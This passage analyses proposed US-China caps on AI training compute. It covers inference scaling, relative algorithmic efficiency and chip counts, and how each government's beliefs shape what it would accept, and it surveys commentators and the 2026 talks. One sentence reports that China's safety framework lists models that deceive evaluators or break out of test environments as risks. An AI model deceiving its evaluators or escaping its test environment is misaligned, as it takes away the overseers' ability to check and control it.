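Still, a fivefold gain in effective compute could cancel a sizable Chinese lead in training methods. Suppose Chinese methods are *a* times as efficient as American ones and a low ceiling binds both countries. The United States can match the Chinese model's answer quality by having its own model reason longer, but that model can then answer fewer questions. The table uses Ord's rule and assumes that both models use the same compute per token.

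| Chinese efficiency advantage (*a*) | Extra American reasoning needed to match | American output at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5x | 6.9 times China's |
| 2 | 2.7x | 3.7 times China's |
| 4 | 7.2x | 1.4 times China's |
| 5 | 10x | the same as China's |

At this rate, China would need about a fivefold efficiency advantage to cancel a tenfold American lead in chips. Across Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks, it would need a threefold to tenfold advantage. But where longer reasoning no longer helps, the United States could not use its extra chips to catch up this way, and China would keep its lead.

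The number of chips matters much less for a single important question. Ord points out that a developer could generate trillions of tokens for one answer before this noticeably affected its total compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. At that rate, it would produce a billion tokens, spread over many parallel attempts, in about 42 minutes. China can't buy these chips under current licenses, but it has more than enough slower ones to do the same. It could therefore put as much inference into one military or scientific problem as the model can use, and the United States' advantage would be that it could work on more such problems at once.

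### Heim and Ord on the value of chips

Lennart Heim argues in a 2025 RAND commentary that policymakers pay too much attention to whether Chinese models match American ones. He compares AI systems to virtual employees who do cognitive work. A country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many of them, in fields from drug discovery and logistics to AI research itself. As these virtual employees raise productivity and speed up innovation, the advantage should compound.

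Heim was writing about export controls, and he expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but they stayed behind on Epoch AI's index. A low cap set by treaty could still bring the two sides' models close to parity, so his argument may apply better to caps than to export controls. Its weakness is that the value of AI work may not grow in proportion to the number of virtual employees. A country would presumably give the first million the most valuable jobs, and the ten-millionth might add very little.

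Ord considers a world in which pre-training has stalled and developers use their additional compute to run models. A legal ceiling on training compute would create much the same situation. He notes that if each task needs 100 times as much inference, a developer can use a new model on only 1 percent as many tasks on the day it is ready. The number of chips a country has would then limit how much it could do with a good model.

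Ord also expects stolen and openly released models to become less valuable, because whoever obtains them still has to pay for inference. This would favor the United States. If a Chinese lab trained the best model under the ceiling and published it, as DeepSeek and Moonshot often do with their models, American companies could run it on ten times as many chips. A leaked American model would be less useful in China, which would have fewer chips to run it on.

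Ord's larger worry is that inference could make training thresholds completely ineffective. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed ceiling, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷, the highest, if it used 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla's results make such a large jump look unlikely in general, because most models stop improving with far less inference than that. But OpenAI demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times as much inference as its smallest reasoning model and did not reach a plateau, so the limit may depend heavily on the task and the model.

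### Using inference to build better models

A developer can also use inference to improve its next model, by having its current model write many answers and training the next one on the best of them. If the two models are the same size, writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. A lab that kept one answer in thirty would therefore use about ten times as much compute to write the answers as to train on the ones it kept. If the cap counted only training, American labs could filter their data far more strictly than Chinese labs could, because they have more chips.

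Ord thinks inference of this kind would count toward the 10²⁵ FLOP training threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A treaty could count it too, but inspectors would have to trace where each lab's training data came from and how much data the lab had thrown away.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is the best example of how far this process can go. It chose its moves with a search that ran its neural network thousands of times, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. Within 72 hours, the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

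Go is an unusually favorable case because every game has a clear winner. Ord says it is not at all clear that the process would work for language models, which might stop improving after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for the process are in place, because inference has become much cheaper and developers favor smaller models, but public data can't show whether any lab is running it.

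AI systems that do research could extend the American advantage in chips to algorithms. Barnett argues that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Under a per-run ceiling, the United States could run ten times as many of these automated researchers. If this let American methods improve sixfold a year while Chinese methods improved threefold, and neither side copied the other, a 1.5-fold Chinese efficiency advantage would disappear in about seven months and a fourfold one in two years.

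Barnett argues about what such models could do, but he doesn't estimate how much they would speed up improvements in methods. Inference is also only part of research. Most innovations in his catalog required researchers to train models, though some needed almost no computation, and automated researchers might find similar ones with little besides inference. A larger automated workforce would have more ideas to test, and its experiments would use chips that the workforce also needs for inference.

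A low ceiling might make automated research easier in one respect. If the law forbids large runs, a new method only has to work in small ones, and an AI system could test it with much less compute. The United States could still run more of these tests, but their smaller size would make it easier for China to run the ones it needed.

### What would shrink the American advantage?

Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce the compute their models need to run. If a Chinese model needed a quarter as many operations per token as an American one, a 10:1 American lead in chips would become a 2.5:1 lead in tokens. This would help China only until American companies adopted the same methods.

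Falling costs also help the side with fewer chips do work that its rival is already doing. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute could do the same amount of a given kind of work 12 to 17 months after its rival. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, based on the cost of running one set of benchmarks, is a 73-fold fall each year, which would cut the delay to about six months. Some of the decline comes from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't help a country whose limit was set in FLOP/s. The United States would also have moved on to harder work during the delay.

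Extra chips matter more when there is plenty of useful work for AI to do, and demand appears to be outgrowing supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. Supply may also be growing faster than that estimate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

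High demand also means that most American chips are already in use. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and served around a billion users. A ban on large training runs would free only a few chips, so the United States might have to take chips from paying customers to devote ten times as much inference as China does to research or military work.

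The treaty could remove the American advantage by limiting total chips, or by limiting inference as well as training. An equal hardware cap would be simplest, because inspectors would only have to count chips. A limit on total FLOP would also require inspectors to measure how much the chips were used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates meters built into chips as still needing research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely.

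A treaty that capped training but allowed unlimited inference would need a way to tell the two apart. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide what they do.

The table shows which side each kind of cap would favor once inference is taken into account. It assumes that Chinese training methods are 1.5 times as efficient, that both sides' models need the same amount of compute to run, and that the United States starts with ten times as many chips and a training run ten times as large.

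| Cap | Better trained model | More inference | Side favored overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run ceiling that binds only the United States, at twice the size of China's largest run | United States | United States | United States |
| Per-run ceiling that binds both | China | United States | United States on most work; China where more inference no longer helps |
| Per-run ceiling that binds both but doesn't count generated training data | uncertain; the United States can afford better data | United States | United States |
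| Per-run ceiling that binds both, plus an equal limit on inference | China | equal | China, slightly |
| Equal limit on total compute, including inference | China | equal | China, slightly |
| Equal hardware cap | China | equal | China, slightly, if its chips perform as well in practice |
| Freeze | United States | United States | United States |

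## How do beliefs about efficiency affect each side's willingness to accept a cap?

Governments would have to decide on a cap without knowing how efficient the other side's laboratories are, so each would rely on its own guess about *a*, Chinese efficiency relative to American efficiency. How much that guess matters depends on whether a government cares about being ahead or only about the size of the gap.

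This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China, both in total and in its largest training run. If a per-run ceiling then binds both countries, their largest runs become the same size. The table shows which country leads in effective compute.

| Chinese efficiency (*a*) | Without a cap | Under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | United States leads by 20x | United States leads by 2x |
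| 1 | United States leads by 10x | neither leads |
| 3 | United States leads by 3.3x | China leads by 3x |

In every row, the ceiling sets the United States back by a factor of ten relative to China. An American government that considered only this change would object equally whatever it believed about Chinese algorithms. A government that cared about being ahead would find the ceiling tolerable if it believed the first row and alarming if it believed the third.

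China gains the same factor of ten whatever it believes about its algorithms. If it is confident in them, it expects to end up ahead of the United States, but if it thinks its laboratories depend on distilling American models, it can expect to draw level at best. China should dislike a freeze in either case, because a freeze would preserve the American lead in the middle column. A confident China might mind a little less, since it could hope to catch up through better methods.

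Confidence about chips makes China less willing to accept a cap, the opposite of the effect of confidence about algorithms. If China expects Huawei to close the gap with Nvidia, accepting any cap on chips means giving up that prospect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks.

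The table also leaves out the compute used to run models after training. Under a per-run ceiling, the United States could still use its extra chips to let its models reason longer, which by Ord's rule of thumb would more than cancel a threefold Chinese efficiency advantage on some work. An American government worried about Chinese efficiency should therefore prefer a per-run ceiling to an equal hardware cap, while a Chinese government confident in its efficiency should prefer the equal hardware cap.

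### Which terms could both sides accept?

A cap can set different limits for each country. Suppose negotiators allow the United States *r* units of compute, in total and per training run, for every unit they allow China, and each government insists only on not falling behind. American effective compute is then *r* and Chinese effective compute is *a*. The United States will accept if *r* is at least its own estimate of *a*, and China will accept if *r* is no larger than China's estimate.

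| American estimate of *a* | Chinese estimate of *a* | Ratios of American to Chinese compute that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | anything from 0.5 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 only |
| 3 | 3 | 3 only |
| 3 | 0.5 | none |

A deal is easiest when each side thinks its own methods are better. In the top row, both would accept an equal cap because both expect to lead under it. In the bottom row, the United States demands at least three times China's compute, and China demands at least twice America's, so no ratio satisfies both.

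A cap might be easier to agree on than to maintain if each government expects it to favor its own side. At least one of them must be wrong, and test results would probably show which after a few rounds of training under the cap. The disappointed government would then have a reason to cheat or withdraw.

The range also shrinks if either side wants more than parity. If both governments thought *a* was 1 and the United States insisted on a twofold lead, it would demand at least twice China's compute, while China would let the United States have no more compute than China. A deal would then require China to rate its own methods at least twice as highly as the Americans rated them.

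### How much fear would it take?

A government that fears AI enough might accept a cap even if it expected to fall behind. Suppose the United States assigns a value of 100 to a future in which it leads, 40 to one in which it trails, and 0 to an AI catastrophe. It is sure it will lead without a cap, and it thinks a cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent.

If it also expects to lead under the cap, the cap is worth 95, and it should sign if it thinks the chance of catastrophe without one is above 5 percent. If it expects to trail, the cap is worth only 38, and it should sign only if it puts that chance above 62 percent. If it thinks leading and trailing are equally likely, the threshold is about a third. These values are made up, but they show that a belief in Chinese efficiency raises how likely catastrophe must seem before a cap is worthwhile, without ruling a cap out.

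Shared fear can make agreement possible even in the case in the previous table that otherwise allows none. If each side would tolerate trailing by a factor of about 2.5, they could agree on a ratio of roughly 1.2 to 1. Each would expect to be behind but would prefer that to an uncontrolled race.

Fear makes a government more willing to sign only if it is fear of AI in general rather than of the rival's AI. An American government that dreads what China would do with a lead will rate trailing at less than 40, which makes it less willing to sign. Fear of accidents and fear of an adversary can easily grow together, because the same improvements in AI increase both.

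Both countries have some fear of the first kind. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which a national standards committee released, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments as risks, according to The Indian Express. The framework is nonbinding guidance for companies. In the United States, 64 percent of adults said in an AP-NORC poll that AI is developing too fast, as josefely (2026) reports in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*. Neither the framework nor the poll shows what either country would give up for safety.

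### Why neither side can easily prove its efficiency

Each government knows its own laboratories better than its rival's, and has reasons to misrepresent how efficient they are. If China wants Washington to drop export controls, it benefits from looking efficient, because controls seem pointless against laboratories that need few chips. But an American government that cares about being ahead would fear an equal cap with an efficient rival, so China has reason to look less efficient if it wants one. In the United States, supporters of export controls can understate Chinese efficiency to argue that the controls work, and companies that oppose regulation can exaggerate it to argue that America must not slow down. Companies in both countries may also exaggerate their own efficiency to impress investors.

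Even an honest laboratory would struggle to prove its efficiency. Training compute depends on how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it was trained on. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone can count V3's parameters, but as Amodei notes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, outsiders can't verify how many tokens it used for training. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on twice as many tokens as it reported, the training would have taken twice as much compute, and DeepSeek would be half as efficient as it appears. Outsiders usually can't check either number for closed American models.

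Inspectors could watch a laboratory train a model with an agreed amount of compute and then test the result. This would show that the laboratory was at least that efficient, though it might reveal the laboratory's methods to a rival country. It couldn't prove that the laboratory had no better methods, because the laboratory might have left them out of the demonstration. Before accepting an equal cap, an American government that feared Chinese efficiency would want to know that Chinese laboratories weren't holding back better methods. China would want the same assurance about American companies, which publish much less.

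An American government that thinks Chinese laboratories are mostly copying through distillation should be less afraid of a low shared cap, since an advantage from copying wouldn't survive it. But the accusation of distillation also makes China look like a country that would break a treaty, and this seems to influence American opinion more.

### Amodei on efficiency and pace

Amodei's January 2025 essay is one of the most detailed arguments that DeepSeek's efficiency was not unusual. He compared V3 with American models 7 to 10 months older and said it came close to them on some important tasks. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be behind the American models by about a factor of two. A model that cost an eighth as much as American models trained a year earlier would therefore have been on trend, and he thought DeepSeek was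 on trend at best. He saw it as new that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected savings.

He also disputed the idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with very little money and few chips. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. He called that report uncertain and gave no exact cost for Sonnet, so readers can't check his comparison.

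If he was right, *a* was about 1 or lower, and a low common ceiling would have produced rough parity or a small American lead. He wouldn't necessarily have welcomed such a ceiling. He wrote that even if the two countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and might end up with a commanding lead. Someone who thinks this would see parity in AI as a loss. His view of caps is inferred here from an essay about export controls, which he argued DeepSeek had made more important.

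By September 2026, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would eventually try to coordinate with others, including China. The plan would limit how fast capabilities improve, but as reported it includes no cap on FLOP or chips.

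He still urged democracies to keep a lead over China "as large as possible" by refusing to sell it advanced chips and by stopping smuggling and unauthorized distillation, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV.

How long the United States could slow down on its own depends on how far behind China is. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, so an American delay of a year or more would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or the chip restrictions widened the gap. This may be why Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter restrictions, although they also make Chinese cooperation harder to secure.

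Anthropic has a commercial interest in this combination, since export controls and action against distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But a slowdown would restrict Anthropic too. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### Trump and Bessent

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, agreed with Amodei that frontier AI development needed to be paced. But Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. We would expect this response from a government that cares about being ahead, and beliefs about Chinese efficiency matter most to such a government. However, Trump was responding to a call for American companies to slow down, so we can't infer how he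 would respond to a cap that also bound China.

Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that American labs had to keep their lead, calling it the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview, reported by The Straits Times, he said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If he thinks the American lead rests on chips, an equal hardware cap would give up the part of that lead he values most. He has not said this. He was also defending the administration's chip policy, so he had a reason to make Chinese chips sound weak.

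### Two American arguments about losing the lead

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the AI safety movement, thinks Chinese laboratories are no more efficient than American ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that America has a tenfold advantage in compute, which he thinks is worth one to two years. He argues that most advances in either country soon reach the other, and that claims of superior Chinese efficiency mostly come from miscounting chips.

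Alexander asks people who think scarcity made Chinese laboratories efficient whether, if having fewer chips is such an advantage, the United States should pass safety laws a hundred times stricter than the current proposals so that its own laboratories can afford fewer chips. He reports that they lose interest in the scarcity argument at this point. The same question applies to a compute cap.

Alexander calculates that current safety proposals would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American lead to about 9.8-fold. An equal compute cap would be a far larger concession because it would remove the whole lead. He doesn't say how much safety would justify such a cap, but he says that letting chip exports cut a 30-fold compute advantage to 1.7-fold would be extremely bad. He would therefore presumably want a great deal of safety in return for parity.

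Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any such trade. They argue that China favors arms control because it expects to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and because it knows it is behind in both models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down helps it. The second reason doesn't depend on Chinese efficiency. They also don't credit DeepSeek with superior methods, and say it almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models.

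Dodge and Hochberg also say that nobody can inspect or cap chip-hours, model weights, engineers or electricity. This seems too strong for chips, because Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that large sites are mostly detectable unless someone deliberately hides them. Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny China chips and chipmaking tools, though they concede that smugglers and cloud rentals already get around the controls. Rejecting a cap while supporting imperfect export controls is less contradictory than it seems, because the controls can slow China down even if some people evade them, whereas a cap could leave the United States behind if China secretly exceeded it by enough.

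Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join only if it thinks an agreement will give it a comparative advantage. If both governments took this attitude, they could sign only when each rated its own methods more highly than the other government rated them. Dodge and Hochberg cite German rearmament under the Versailles Treaty and Soviet arms control violations, which give some reason to expect cheating but little evidence of whether inspectors could detect large computing sites. Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, and the two recommend promoting American industry. They also disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article on verification, which they then edited.

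### What Chinese officials and researchers say

The Chinese officials quoted in these debates don't mention algorithmic efficiency as a reason to accept or refuse a cap. On September 14, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about calls to slow AI and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied that threat narratives and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the spokesman was responding to Amodei's framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing AI. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive consequences of any safety proposal that is also meant to preserve American leadership.

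The state-run Global Times was harsher. In a passage that Alberto quotes, it called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI and keep the United States dominant. Global Times is often more combative than Chinese diplomats, so the passage may not show how Beijing would negotiate.

Chinese researchers have been more specific about what Beijing might want in return. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in the story carried by NDTV, that if the United States wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove "containment measures" such as export controls. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere. Both were talking about cooperation in general, not a cap.

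Meeting Jiang's condition would disadvantage the United States in a way that depends on the cap. Under a low per-run ceiling, more chips wouldn't enlarge China's biggest training run, but they would let China do more experiments and run more copies of its models. An American government confident in its own methods might accept that, but one that feared Chinese efficiency would be giving up the chip advantage it was counting on to offset that efficiency.

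People in Chinese laboratories complain about lacking compute more than they boast of doing without it, at least when they talk about the United States. Remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, on chip bans and by Lin Junyang on the compute gap suggest that neither sees better algorithms as a replacement for chips. An equal cap might appeal to them, but that is an inference, since neither was discussing a treaty. Both also had reason to stress the shortage if they wanted more money or chips.

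Alexander gives a different account of Chinese thinking, based mostly on personal conversations. He says Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, will accept models one to two years behind in the meantime, and hopes to win by putting AI to use in factories, robots and weapons. He adds that the Chinese, with Liang as a notable exception, don't really believe in superintelligence. If this is right, Beijing would care less about who has the best model and would lose little from a per-run ceiling. It would object much more to a limit on the chips that run AI. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence would also fear it less, and so have less reason to accept a cap.

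China's official statements express both technological ambition and interest in cooperating on AI safety. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Xi told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a statement from the state news agency Xinhua relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither statement shows how much of its technological ambition Beijing would give up for safety.

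### The talks of 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit compute. They held AI talks in May 2024, under President Biden. In May 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep advanced models away from non-state groups.

The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September in the United States, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same negotiators were also discussing tariffs and new trade and investment councils. As a result, either side could offer concessions on AI in exchange for something unrelated, such as access to Chinese rare earths, and a trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

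After Xi's visit to the White House later that month, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks points out that these arrangements include no means of verification or enforcement, and wouldn't restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them.

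Bessent described the plans in more detail in a November speech, quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the countries to warn each other promptly about serious incidents and to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. This might help both sides judge what models can do, but it wouldn't show how much compute went into a model, so it would do little to settle the argument about efficiency.

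On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next talks were still due that month. Nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether those talks took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and reached the military AI agreement that Bessent described. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. That week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against Washington's new chip rules. By late November, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor the military commitment, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of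 military AI*.

As of early December 2026, neither government seems to have publicly proposed a numerical compute cap or officially responded to the caps that researchers have proposed. No FLOP ceiling, chip quota or freeze appears in the published accounts of the talks. Officials may have discussed such ideas privately, and unofficial meetings between experts would be a natural place to try them out.

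Those meetings are known as Track Two talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who has taken part in them, credits years of quiet discussion for the 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). A compute cap would be much harder to agree on, because both countries would have to give up something they are competing for. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat whose organization runs several such talks, told KPBS that both sides' fear of "being held back" makes AI one of the most difficult subjects to discuss.
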